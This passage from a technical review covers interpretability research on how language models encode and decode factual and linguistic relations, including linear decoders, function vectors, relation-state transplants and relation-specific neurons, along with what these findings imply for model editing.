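Language and tense, which depend on the surface of a sentence, were already readable in early layers, while truth and, in Llama, fact or opinion were most readable in the middle layers. Asking about truth with the answers "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" made almost no difference in Llama at any layer, but in Gemma the choice mattered in the early layers and much less by the middle. For the language of a sentence, Llama's F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.90 when the question was in Italian, and Gemma's fell from 0.62 to 0.51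 in both Italian and Spanish. A linear map fitted to one wording may therefore describe a particular prompt as well as the relation, to an extent that depends on the model.

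## Whether a linear decoder is specific to its relation

A linear map that takes "Lyon" to "France" might extract the country a city lies in, or it might extract something broader, such as an association with France that Lyon shares with French dishes, French surnames and the Eiffel Tower. Both versions give the right answer for cities, so testing the map on more cities can't distinguish them, but testing it on dishes and surnames can. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) does this systematically, applying each relation's linear map, which the paper calls its decoder, to the subjects of every other relation in the collection.

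### Every decoder on every relation

The method, cross-evaluation, produces a square table. Each row belongs to the relation that supplied the decoder, and each column to the relation that supplied the test questions:

F[j, l] = share of relation l's subjects for which decoder j outputs the right object

The diagonal contains each decoder's score on its own relation. If every decoder were specific, all other entries would be close to zero. A high entry in the row for cities and the column for dishes would mean that a decoder fitted to cities and their countries also works for dishes and their countries of origin.

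Christ and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but they compare the decoder's top token with the first token of the correct object, not with the model's own answer. A decoder that reproduced all of the model's mistakes would be marked wrong on each one. A low score can therefore mean that the decoder is poor or that the model's own answers are wrong.

They started with GPT-J and the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues. Most decoders did best on their own relation, and the table of scores was close to diagonal, but several off-diagonal entries exceeded 0.7. Some of these have mundane explanations. For example, the decoder for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

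The original relations overlap little in meaning, so the researchers built a larger collection of 79 with deliberate overlaps, including several relations each for gender, countries, colours, years and opposites. High scores formed blocks of relations with a common property. The decoders for the gender associated with a personal characteristic, a university degree and an occupation each scored about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation decoder scored higher on the characteristic relation than that relation's own decoder. The decoders for the inside and outside colours of fruit scored only about 0.3 on their own relations, but did about equally well on each other's. Another block contained relations with countries as answers, such as the country of a landmark or of a language. Scores were zero between blocks with no common property. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed the same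 kind of block structure.

Christ and colleagues conclude from this that linear decoders mostly extract coarse properties of the subject, such as its country or gender, and do not represent particular relations.

The gender block is weak support for this conclusion. Guessing between two answers scores about 0.5, and a decoder moved from occupations to degrees keeps an offset that favours "man" and "woman", even if its matrix extracts nothing useful from the new subjects. The country block is better evidence, because an offset alone can't produce France for one landmark and Japan for another.

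### What the members of a block share

The blocks did not always match the researchers' intended categories. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of actors, authors, athletes and other people. A decoder for the gender of a role evidently doesn't extract a general gender property that names share.

The relations about age did not form a block. They included the young of an animal, the age at which a famous person died, and whether an occupation suggests somebody young or old. These relations share a concept, but their answers are animals, numbers and adjectives. This suggests that some blocks reflect a shared set of answers more than a shared concept.

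Shared answers can't explain the block for opposites, though, because nouns and adjectives have different opposites. The decoders in that block must do something similar to different words. In another block, the decoder can find the answer by copying part of the subject, such as the company that makes a chip or the mathematician after whom a theorem is named. Chips and theorems have nothing else in common. "Property extractor" describes the country block well, but finding an opposite and copying part of a name are operations.

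### Forty-seven decoders in under a million numbers

If decoders share so much, storing a full matrix for each should be wasteful. One full matrix for GPT-J has about 16.8 million entries (4,096 × 4,096), and 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of small arrays that multiply together to produce the matrix for any relation. The simpler of their two designs is equivalent to

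W_r = Σ c_k(r) · U G_k V

The matrix V reduces the subject's hidden state to a short list of numbers. Each G_k is a small matrix that transforms this list, and U expands the result back to full size. All relations share V, U and the matrices G_k. Only the weights c_k(r) differ between relations, and the network calculates them from a vector for the relation.

If V and U have an inner size of 100 and there are eight matrices G_k, the network has 4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 × 8 × 100 = 931,968 parameters. These sizes lie within the range the researchers searched. They trained the networks on the correct objects and left the language model unchanged. Networks with fewer than a million parameters outperformed both baselines, which were separate low-rank matrices for each relation and the Jacobian method of Hernandez and colleagues. The Jacobian method scored 0.41 on average.

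The three projection matrices account for most of the parameters, so any network this small in their search reads the subject through at most 100 directions, which all 47 relations must share. By contrast, many of the edits by Hernandez and colleagues worked best with more than 100 directions for a single relation. The compression result supports the idea that relations need only a small part of the hidden state, but not that each relation has its own part.

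The reduction from 788 million parameters is less dramatic than it sounds, because that is the number needed to store full matrices, which nobody had shown to be necessary. The data contain over 10,000 facts, so even a million parameters amount to nearly 100 per fact, and a network could use some of them to memorise answers. The comparison with the Jacobian method is also uneven, since that method used eight examples per relation and no training.

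The results were less impressive on subjects the networks had not seen in training. On the larger collection, the networks scored 0.42 on these subjects, compared with 0.30 for always answering with a relation's most common object. This baseline is harder to beat than the random guessing that Hernandez and colleagues used. The networks beat it on 49 of the 79 relations, matched it on 8 and did worse on 22.

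The small networks did depend on structure in the hidden states. When Christ and colleagues gave each subject and object a random vector instead, small networks couldn't learn even the training facts. Overlap in meaning doesn't fully explain the compression either, because the original 47 relations compress well even though their cross-evaluation table is almost diagonal. The researchers take this as a sign of further regularities across relations, but don't identify them.

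### Decoders for relations outside the training set

A tensor network can also produce a decoder for a relation it was not trained on, because it only needs a vector for the relation. If it has learned how relations vary, this should work for many new relations. For 20 relations left out of the larger collection, its decoders did better than always giving the most common answer in 15 cases, and better than the Jacobian decoder in 12. But it succeeded only on relations so similar to one in the training set that the two relations' decoders were already interchangeable. For a new relation about countries, the network could in effect reuse a country decoder.

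The results were different for arithmetic. Christ and colleagues built 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", and held out about a quarter of them from training. Over three runs, the network scored 0.992 on the training relations and 0.96 on the held-out ones. Arithmetic relations vary regularly, so a decoder for "plus 7" can be inferred from those for "plus 6" and "plus 8", whereas no such sequence connects "mother of" to "currency of". Christ and colleagues also suggest that a more linear arrangement may help, but they don't establish what causes the difference.

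The arithmetic result shows that the property-extractor reading doesn't apply to every linear decoder. The number 13 must give 19 when the relation is "plus 6" and 10 when it is "minus 3". One property of 13 can't supply both answers, so the arithmetic decoders have to be specific to their relations, although most linear decoders for facts about the world seem not to be.

### What this would mean for an edit

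Suppose a model's answers about a person's birthplace and native language both depend on the same country property in the hidden state at the person's name. Changing that property from France to Japan would then change both answers. If the two relations depended on exactly the same directions in the hidden state, no edit could change one answer without changing the other.

This consequence for editing is an inference, because Christ and colleagues tested no edits. They remark only that isolating properties such as gender, nationality or religion might make it possible to alter "broad classes".

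Cross-evaluation also leaves a gap in the argument because it mostly compares relations with different subjects, while the side effects of an edit depend mainly on whether two relations of the same subject share directions.

Two decoders can also give the same answers without reading the same directions. For example, a hidden state might store the country twice, in coordinates 1 and 2. If one decoder read coordinate 1 and the other read coordinate 2, each would work perfectly on the other's relation, but editing coordinate 1 would not change the second decoder's output. The interchangeable decoders probably do share directions, but confirming this would require comparing the directions or making an edit.

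### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked whether the relation is needed to predict how well a decoder will work, rather than trying one relation's decoder on another. They used OLMo-3-7B, a model with published training data, and measured faithfulness by its original definition, agreement with the model's top answer. LREs agreed with the model on 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of people's fathers, similar to the results in GPT-J.

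Their tool, the entity lens, estimates what the model is ready to output about an entity before anyone asks a particular question. For a country, it uses the prompt "{} is known for" with eight other countries in turn, and calculates the Jacobian from the hidden state at the country's name to the final state. It then applies the average of these Jacobians to the country of interest. There are two versions:

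Contrastive lens: average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Noncontrastive lens: average of Jᵢs

Here s is the hidden state of the country of interest and sᵢ is the hidden state of reference country i. The contrastive version subtracts what the countries have in common. For Russia, it should rank "vodka" and "Kremlin" above "Europe", which Spain and Italy would share. Neither version uses the wording of the relation or any of its objects.

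The lens ranks the whole vocabulary. For each subject, the researchers found the rank of the answer that the model gives when the prompt does contain the relation, then took the median over subjects. The median rank was about 7th for capitals and about 32,000th for company CEOs. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between the contrastive lens score and the faithfulness of the LRE was 0.74. The researchers used the same layer for all relations.

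Relations with few possible answers might be easy for both methods, but controlling for the average number of subjects per object raised the lens's correlation to 0.76. That average predicted faithfulness weakly, with a correlation of 0.36. Controlling for how probable the answers are in general text gave almost the same figure, and controlling for both gave 0.78. Eleven of the relations are about people, but the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out.

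Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability depends largely on what the subject's representation already contains. To check this independently, they let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the relation's object appeared. Objects that appeared more often tended to rank higher in the lens, with a correlation of 0.57 across 14 relations.

The conclusion covers only relations between named entities, because "is known for" makes no sense as a prompt about a verb or an adjective. For words, the kind of relation does seem to matter. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) fitted constrained linear maps to related and unrelated word pairs, using vectors from GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Inflection and derivation (forming one word from another) were almost perfectly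 linear. Errors were substantially higher for relations of meaning and for encyclopedic facts, especially where one word can have several correct partners.

### Where the prediction fails

The lens is inaccurate for relations with very few or very many possible answers. It greatly underestimates LREs for the gender of a name and the continent of a landmark, which have few possible answers. A name isn't known for its gender, so "man" and "woman" rank low in the lens, but a decoder that only has to choose between them can still do well. The lens overestimates LREs for fathers, mothers and CEOs, where nearly every subject has a different answer and the LREs match the model in only 5 to 7% of cases.

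For a person's university, the model's first token is "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the data, even though the relation appears to have many answers. A decoder that always output "University" would therefore agree with the model 59% of the time, which matches the LRE's faithfulness of 0.59. The score is no evidence that the LRE identifies anyone's university, though it doesn't prove that the LRE ignores the person. In six of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the distinct objects share their first token with another object.

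Valer and colleagues propose a score that would help detect such cases. It compares the uncertainty in the model's average answer with the average uncertainty for individual subjects:

collapse = 1 − H(average distribution) + average H(individual distribution)

H is the entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1. If the model gives the same distribution for every subject, the two entropies cancel and the score is 1. If it is certain about each subject and its answers are evenly spread, the score is 0. A relation with a score near 1 is trivially linear, even if its faithfulness is high. Rohweder and colleagues instead counted the average number of subjects per object, which misses the problem when one answer is far more common than the others.

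First tokens caused another error with a much larger effect. In OLMo's tokenizer, the birth year " 1743" begins with a separate token for the space. The model and the LRE both predicted a space, so two relations about presidents received a perfect faithfulness of 1.00. Moving the space into the prompt reduced their scores to 0.74 and 0.79. Without this correction, the correlation across the 28 relations would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. The correction is sensible, but the result depends heavily on how two relations are scored.

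Results were more mixed in the other six models. The contrastive lens's correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B, except in Qwen3 8B with the original prompt, where it was only 0.34. After seeing this, the researchers found that Qwen3 8B had unusually large hidden states at the first position in the text. Adding a line break before the subject raised the correlation to 0.66. A much simpler method, which applies the model's output matrix directly to the subject's hidden state, reached 0.79 in Qwen3 8B. In OLMo it reached only 0.21, far below the lens, so neither method is best in every model.

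Within a single relation, the lens poorly predicts which individual facts the LRE gets right. The median correlation was 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. One reason is that the model may represent a name as the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" near the top, which fits the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. An edit at such a name would start from a state that partly represents someone else.

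### Exchanging the parts of two decoders

Rohweder and colleagues also swapped components between pairs of decoders. Only the term βWs in an LRE depends on the subject. If W extracts relation-specific information, replacing it with another relation's W should make the answer wrong.

One experiment swapped the matrices of two linear decoders, one for a country's capital and one for its largest city, while each decoder kept its own offset. It used 22 countries, such as Australia and Brazil, where these are different cities and the model knows both. The capital decoder was right for 12 countries with either matrix. The largest-city decoder was right for 12 with its own matrix and 8 with the other decoder's. For 24 athletes, swapping matrices between the decoders for playing position and sport barely changed the results. The capital decoder's offset alone produced no correct capitals, so the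 answers did depend on the information the matrices extracted about each country.

This bears on isolation more directly than the cross-evaluation table, because both relations concern the same subjects. If one matrix serves for both, the two decoders probably read overlapping information about the country, and the offset determines which city they output. Editing the hidden state at "Australia" along the directions that W reads would then probably change the model's answers for both its largest city and its capital. Changing the offset can't correct just one country's capital, because the offset is the same for every country. These are again inferences, because Rohweder and colleagues recombined decoders without editing the model.

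Capitals and largest cities may be an unusually close pair, since both answers are cities in the same country. When the decoder combined a matrix estimated from prompts about currencies with the offset for capitals, it produced only 6 correct capitals. Position and sport are even closer, because a quarterback must play American football. The most informative pair would have been mothers and fathers, which share 748 subjects, but those decoders almost never produce the right name. The result also depends on β, which the researchers set to 3 after looking at an earlier experiment with some of the same subjects.

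Xia and Kalita's decoders for plurals and past tenses lost little accuracy without their offsets, so the matrix can't be as interchangeable for those relations.

### How often the training data mention a fact

Faithfulness may depend on what the subject's representation contains. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) point to the training data to explain why some facts are so much more prominent there than others. They used OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose training text is public, and searched about 2 trillion tokens to count how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. They also tested GPT-J, using counts from whole documents.

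For each of 24 factual relations, they fitted an LRE and used its inverse to edit subjects, as Hernandez and colleagues did. They preferred to measure the success of these edits rather than faithfulness, because a decoder can score high on faithfulness when a model predicts the same token very often. They also left out the relation between landmarks and their continents, in which 74% of the answers are Antarctica.

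Edit success correlated more strongly with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). For OLMo-7B, average edit success exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer repetitions, although three models are too few to establish this.

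Merullo and colleagues also tested eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that had already passed the threshold at an early checkpoint were very likely to have good LREs at that checkpoint. The number of repetitions therefore seems to matter more than the stage of training.

A model can also know a relation without having a good linear map for it. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits using the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. At one point in training, by contrast, edits for dishes and their countries succeeded 65% of the time, although the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. By the end of training, edit success and accuracy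 were within 11 percentage points of each other on average.

The researchers also trained a regression on OLMo that uses LRE quality to estimate how often an object appears in the training text, and then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's output probabilities and accuracy.

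These are correlations, and nobody changed the training data to test whether more repetitions produce a linear map. Frequent pairs may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many kinds of sentence they appear in. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between joint frequency and LRE faithfulness, well below the 0.74 for their lens and the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found. The studies used different models, counts and measures of success, so the gap doesn't contradict the earlier finding, but it suggests that frequency predicts some kinds of linearity better than others.

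The thresholds indicate that edits based on LREs are likely to succeed on widely repeated facts. Rare facts are harder to edit, though models often get them wrong and people might most want to correct them. Merullo and colleagues did not check whether the successful edits changed other facts about the same subject.

### A sum of attributes and a selector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can retrieve the right attribute from a hidden state that holds many, which none of these studies explains. The paper proves that the mechanism works in a small transformer. The subject's vector contains the answers, and a small network selects one of them. In older theoretical accounts, subjects have arbitrary vectors and the model's weights store the facts like a lookup table.

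In the proof, each possible answer has a code made of +1s and −1s. A subject's vector consists of blocks, one per relation, and each block contains the code of the subject's answer. Suppose that Miles Davis has the code (1, −1) for his birthplace in block 1 and (−1, −1) for his instrument in block 2. His vector is then (1, −1, −1, −1). The question contributes the number j of the relation it asks for, which is 2 for the instrument. For each block l, the network calculates a penalty of 2|l − j|, and transforms each entry v of the block into

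max(v − penalty, 0) − max(−v − penalty, 0)

In block 2 the penalty is 0, and this formula returns v unchanged. In block 1 the penalty is 2, which is larger than any entry, so both terms are 0. Adding the blocks gives (−1, −1), the code for the instrument.

For N subjects and R relations, 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions are enough. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153 dimensions. This number grows in proportion to the number of relations but only slowly with the number of subjects.

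In this construction, relations are perfectly isolated. Each one depends only on its own block, so changing block 2 changes Davis's instrument and can't affect his birthplace. The blocks need not line up with individual coordinates. In general, the subject's vector is a sum of one component for each attribute, and a linear map can recover each component.

Ordinary training produced a similar solution. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts, and models with 128 dimensions learned all 16 relations perfectly. Models whose subject vectors were fixed at random values needed 512 dimensions to do the same. In the models with trained subject vectors, linear maps recovered nearly every attribute of new subjects, and edits to one attribute mostly left the others unchanged.

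A further experiment supports the idea of a general selector. The researchers invented a new set of random facts and used the trained model's linear maps to calculate the subject vectors that would encode them. Without retraining, the old network answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done.

The mechanism breaks down when there are too few dimensions, because the blocks then have to share them and the relations begin to interfere. With 24 to 48 dimensions for 16 relations, between 78% and 84% of the wrong answers were true of the right subject but belonged to another relation, such as Davis's birthplace in answer to a question about his instrument. The rate expected by chance is 0.37% of errors.

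Whether large models work like this is much less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Each probe took the hidden state at the subject and predicted the vector that the output layer uses for the first token of the answer. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, it averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. For people, the score was 0.44 before the first layer, so later layers add a good deal of information about the subject.

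Another language model, Claude, had compiled these facts, so the researchers repeated the test in three of the models with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The right token came first in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The rate varied widely between relations. In Llama-3.1 8B, it was 86% for the languages a person speaks and 35% for place of birth.

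These probes show that many attributes are linearly readable, but not that each has its own subspace. Each main probe could use up to 512 directions. Films have twelve relations in the data, and twelve separate subspaces of that size would need 6,144 dimensions, more than the 4,096 in Llama-3.1 8B. The probes may need far fewer than 512 directions, but the study doesn't report how many they use or how much their subspaces overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for large models is only correlational.

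The theory also assumes random facts, so knowing a subject's answer for one relation gives no information about the others, and the model has to store each separately. A real person's birthplace, citizenship and native language are closely connected, and Ravfogel and colleagues expect the best encoding of such facts to reflect these connections. A model could then use one country component for several relations, as the blocks of interchangeable decoders suggest. This would save dimensions, but birthplace and native language would no longer each have a block that an edit could change alone.

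## Changing which relation a question asks for

In the small transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, the question supplies a number that selects one block of the subject's vector. A large language model needs a signal that does the same job. If an edit switched this signal from "currency" to "capital" and changed nothing else, a prompt asking for Germany's currency would produce "Berlin", in the same language and format as the original answer.

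### Finding the relation at the end of the prompt

Wang and colleagues located the signal at the last token of the prompt by adding noise to some of the words and restoring the original hidden states one at a time, a method called causal mediation analysis. The prompts, such as "Given banana, the color of this food is", covered about 3,500 facts in 22 relations, all of which the model answered correctly. The researchers measured how much each restored state helped:

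effect of a state = P(object, with noise and that state restored) − P(object, with noise)

In an invented example, if noise on the words for the relation cut the probability of "yellow" from 0.8 to 0.1 and restoring one state raised it to 0.6, that state's effect would be 0.5. A state may carry the relation signal if restoring it raises the probability when the noise is on the relation but not when it is on the subject. In Llama 2 7B, the last token has such states only in layers 9 to 15, a narrower range than in Mistral-7B.

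Transplants of last-token states between prompts tested whether a signal that repairs one prompt also works in another, for capitals and nine other relations. For food colours, one pair of prompts was "Given milk, the color of this food is" and "Given blueberry, the taste of this food is". After a transplant from the milk prompt to the blueberry prompt, the answer "blue" would mean that only the relation had moved, while "white" would mean that information about milk had moved too.

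Over all ten relations, when copying ended between layers 9 and 17, the model gave the new relation's answer for the old subject in 82.3% to 91.3% of cases and the other subject's answer in 2.9% to 8.5%. Wang and colleagues describe these states as free of leakage from the subject, which is slightly too strong because the other subject's answer sometimes appeared. When copying ended between layers 5 and 8, at most 8.3% of the transplants worked, although the relation already has an effect there. Perhaps the later layers still read the original relation from the prompt.

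Although the transplant copies a whole series of states, only the deepest one affects the prediction of the next token. The model computes the later layers at that position from this state and from the other tokens, which the transplant leaves unchanged. Replacing one vector of 4,096 numbers is therefore enough to change which relation the question asks for. It is unknown whether replacing only a few directions within that vector would also be enough, because the researchers always copied all of it.

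### Rewriting a question

The extracted states also work when the prompt contains no relation. When Wang and colleagues inserted them into prompts such as "Given Germany," the model answered about as accurately as it did with complete questions for most relations, with exceptions such as stars' constellations and company CEOs. Accuracy varied little with the subject of the prompt that the state came from.

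The most practical test was relation rewriting. For each relation, the researchers combined ten subjects with a hundred other relations to make a thousand questions, some of them meaningless, and inserted the state for the relation they wanted. With the inserted state at its original strength, accuracy ranged from 71.5% for superheroes' real names to 91.8% for athletes' sports, and was 86.5% for capitals. Doubling the strength made little difference. The method also worked in open-ended writing. When asked for information about France with the "capital of" state inserted, the model wrote a paragraph about Paris.

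As a baseline, the researchers added a correction to the prompt ("Actually, I am asking the capital city"), which succeeded in only 1.8% to 15.8% of cases. The request is simple, so such low success rates suggest a problem with the wording or the scoring, and the comparison probably exaggerates the edit's advantage.

Wang and colleagues measured only one side effect, leakage of the other subject. They did not check whether the model could still answer the original question later in the same conversation, or whether the inserted state carried over other features of its source prompt. The transplants were unlikely to reveal such features because both prompts followed the same template. The rewriting tests worked even with differently worded questions, which is some evidence that the signal does not depend on the template.

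The separation of relation and subject also has limits. For past tenses and comparatives, the subject has an effect at the last token from the first layer, before the relation does, so there is no window of layers in which only the relation has an effect. The window is also less distinct when the relation comes before the subject, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is". The clean separation may therefore come partly from a template that names the subject first and ends with the relation.

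### Function vectors and what later tests found

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, had found a related signal the year before. They gave models prompts with ten examples of a task, such as pairing words with their opposites, followed by a new word. Then they looked for the attention heads that carried information about the task. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and GPT-J has 448 in total.

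The search resembled the one for relation states. Todd and colleagues recorded each head's average output on intact prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the more important the head. The ten heads with the largest average effect across all tasks supply the function vector for a task t:

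v_t = sum of the ten heads' average outputs on task t

The same ten heads produce a different vector for each task, such as antonyms or capitals. When the researchers added a task's vector to the last token's hidden state at layer 9, in a prompt that contained only the query word, GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Accuracy was 83.2% for capitals, 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for past tenses. These figures include only query words that the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

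A function vector sets off a computation in later layers, which fits the sharp fall in its effect when the researchers added it late in the network. It can't be an offset that leads from each word to its answer. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. The vector also does more than favour likely answers. A vector rebuilt to favour the same hundred words as the original gave the correct antonym only 4.8% of the time, although it gave the correct capital 58.1% of the time.

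One side effect, visible from the start, was that after the vector for English-to-French translation produced the right French word, GPT-J sometimes continued in French and translated the rest of the sentence.

Later work has narrowed these results considerably. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried function vectors and the closely related task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families. The effects varied widely, and several families showed no improvement or became worse even after extensive tuning. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports better results on 12 tasks in six models, but the vectors worked best where a model already did well without them, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Average accuracy almost never fell below the level without the vector, but this compares each task only with itself, so it isn't evidence about side effects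 on other tasks.

The strongest evidence against a pure relation signal comes from *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), which extracted function vectors for seven relations from three kinds of prompt: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. In four Llama and Qwen models, vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular if one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 if they came from the same type of prompt.

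Opiełka and colleagues also built "concept vectors" from a different set of heads. They compared each head's outputs on all pairs of prompts and chose the heads whose outputs were most similar when two prompts illustrated the same relation, whatever their format. In each of the four models, none of the five best heads by this measure was among the five with the largest causal effect.

They tested both kinds of vector on prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. For the word "salty", Llama-3.1 70B originally favoured the beginning of the French translation, and "sweet" had a probability of only 2%. Adding an antonym vector raised the following tokens most, in percentage points:

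| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts transferred the language along with the relation, and the one from multiple-choice prompts transferred mostly the format. In both cases the unintended change was about as large as the intended change in the matching format. Concept vectors avoided this problem, but across all the tests they had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and almost no effect in prompts without examples. The heads that represent the relation most cleanly are therefore not the ones that mainly determine the answer.

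*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. In Pythia models, a group of heads that acted as cancellers on one task supported correct answers on an antonym task. Switching off a head because it harms one relation could therefore weaken another.

### Reading the relation from separate heads

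In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) report that attention heads are also a good place to read the relation. They gave four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, passages with two names blanked out and asked for the completed text. They tested whether a linear probe could identify the relation between the two names from the model's internal values just before the model wrote the second name. The passages came from FewRel, a collection of sentences labelled with relations such as "child" or "crosses".

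Popovič and Färber compared several sets of values. The most successful were the separate contributions of the heads. At the position of the probe, head h contributes

Δ_h = W_h Σ_j a_h(j) v_h(j)

Here v_h(j) is the information the head takes from token j, a_h(j) is the weight it gives that token, and the matrix W_h converts the sum into the coordinates of the hidden state. For each relation, the researchers kept the 3,000 numbers that best distinguished it from the others in the training examples.

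With five possible relations and five training examples of each, a probe on the separate contributions in Llama-3.1 8B was 91.1% accurate. Accuracy was 86.8% for a probe on the undivided attention values and 85.9% for one on the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Using only what the heads took from the end of the first name reduced accuracy to 64.6%, so most of the useful information about the relation came from other words in the passage.

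The 91.1% somewhat overstates what the model itself could use, because the model adds the heads' contributions before passing them to later layers. If one head contributed (1, 0) and another (−1, 0), the probe would receive two informative values, but their sum would be zero. The score for the undivided values better indicates how much information is available to later layers.

With all sixteen relations, the average F1 score was between 66.8% and 72.1%, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1 8B, the F1 score was 99.2% for a star's constellation and 39.8% for "part of". Popovič and Färber also measured the probe's precision, the share of its predictions for a relation that were right. They found that precision was lower for relations with many different objects in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and for relations between entities that often have several relations to each other, such as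 a person and the city where they were born, worked and died.

Precision was also lower when the probe relied on more heads. To measure this, the researchers multiplied each value by the weight that separated the predicted relation from its competitors, summed the results for each head, and counted how many heads accounted for 95% of the total. Relations with a narrow range of answers, such as constellation, could be easier to isolate if their signal is concentrated in a few heads. But the count describes the probe, not the model's computation, and a probe may spread its weights over many heads simply because the task is hard.

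Relations whose examples used similar words were easier to classify, so the probe may have learned vocabulary instead of relations. However, only 5% to 8% of its errors closely followed such cues, so vocabulary is unlikely to fully explain its accuracy. Popovič and Färber suggest that several relations between the same two entities may occupy overlapping directions. They changed nothing inside the models, so their study does not show whether editing one of these relations would disturb the others.

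### Switching off neurons chosen for one relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, did measure the effect on other relations. They studied twelve relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. A neuron in their study is one column of a weight matrix in the MLP, and it produces a single number for each token.

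To find the neurons for a relation, the researchers took prompts about that relation and four times as many about other relations. For each neuron, they ranked all the prompts by the neuron's average output and scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if the prompts about the relation all come first and about 0.2 if the order is random. They selected the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons, or 0.36% of the 835,584 candidates in the smaller model. They then set these neurons' outputs to zero while the model answered questions about 50 other facts for each relation.

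Accuracy on the chosen relation fell clearly in most cases, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Accuracy fell to zero only for landmarks' countries in the larger model. The neurons matter mostly in combination. In the smaller model, 103 answers across the twelve relations stayed correct without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. Switching off the additional 2,000 alone made only 25 of those answers wrong.

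These experiments show that the neurons have a causal effect, but not that they represent the relation itself. Liu and colleagues used different subjects for selection and testing, which rules out neurons for particular companies or people but not neurons for companies in general. A general company neuron would respond to questions about CEOs and not to most of the comparison prompts, so the selection method could misclassify it as a CEO neuron. The researchers found that the neurons for CEOs overlap with those for the concept "company", although most neurons in their comparison belonged only to a relation or only to a concept.

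The person-to-mother and person-to-father relations are the only pair with many subjects in common. They share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shared subjects may be responsible. If so, the method separates relations least well when two questions are about the same person, which is also where isolation is hardest.

### How large the effects on other relations are

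Liu and colleagues expressed a side effect as the proportion of a relation's accuracy that disappears when another relation's neurons are off:

drop = (original accuracy − new accuracy) / original accuracy

Some of these drops were large. Switching off the neurons for athletes' sports strongly affected answers about their playing positions in both models, but the reverse was not true. The researchers attribute this to the model needing to identify the sport before it can name the position. Switching off the neurons for fathers affected answers about mothers. Less predictably, switching off the neurons for stars' constellations affected answers about the continents of landmarks, perhaps because both involve location.

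Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on others. In the smaller model, switching off the neurons for any of five other relations improved accuracy on mothers. Switching off the CEO neurons slightly improved answers about company headquarters in both models. Switching off the neurons for landmarks' countries made the smaller model better at naming landmarks' continents but made the larger one worse. Liu and colleagues call this interference and suggest that some neurons disrupt the model's answers to questions about other relations.

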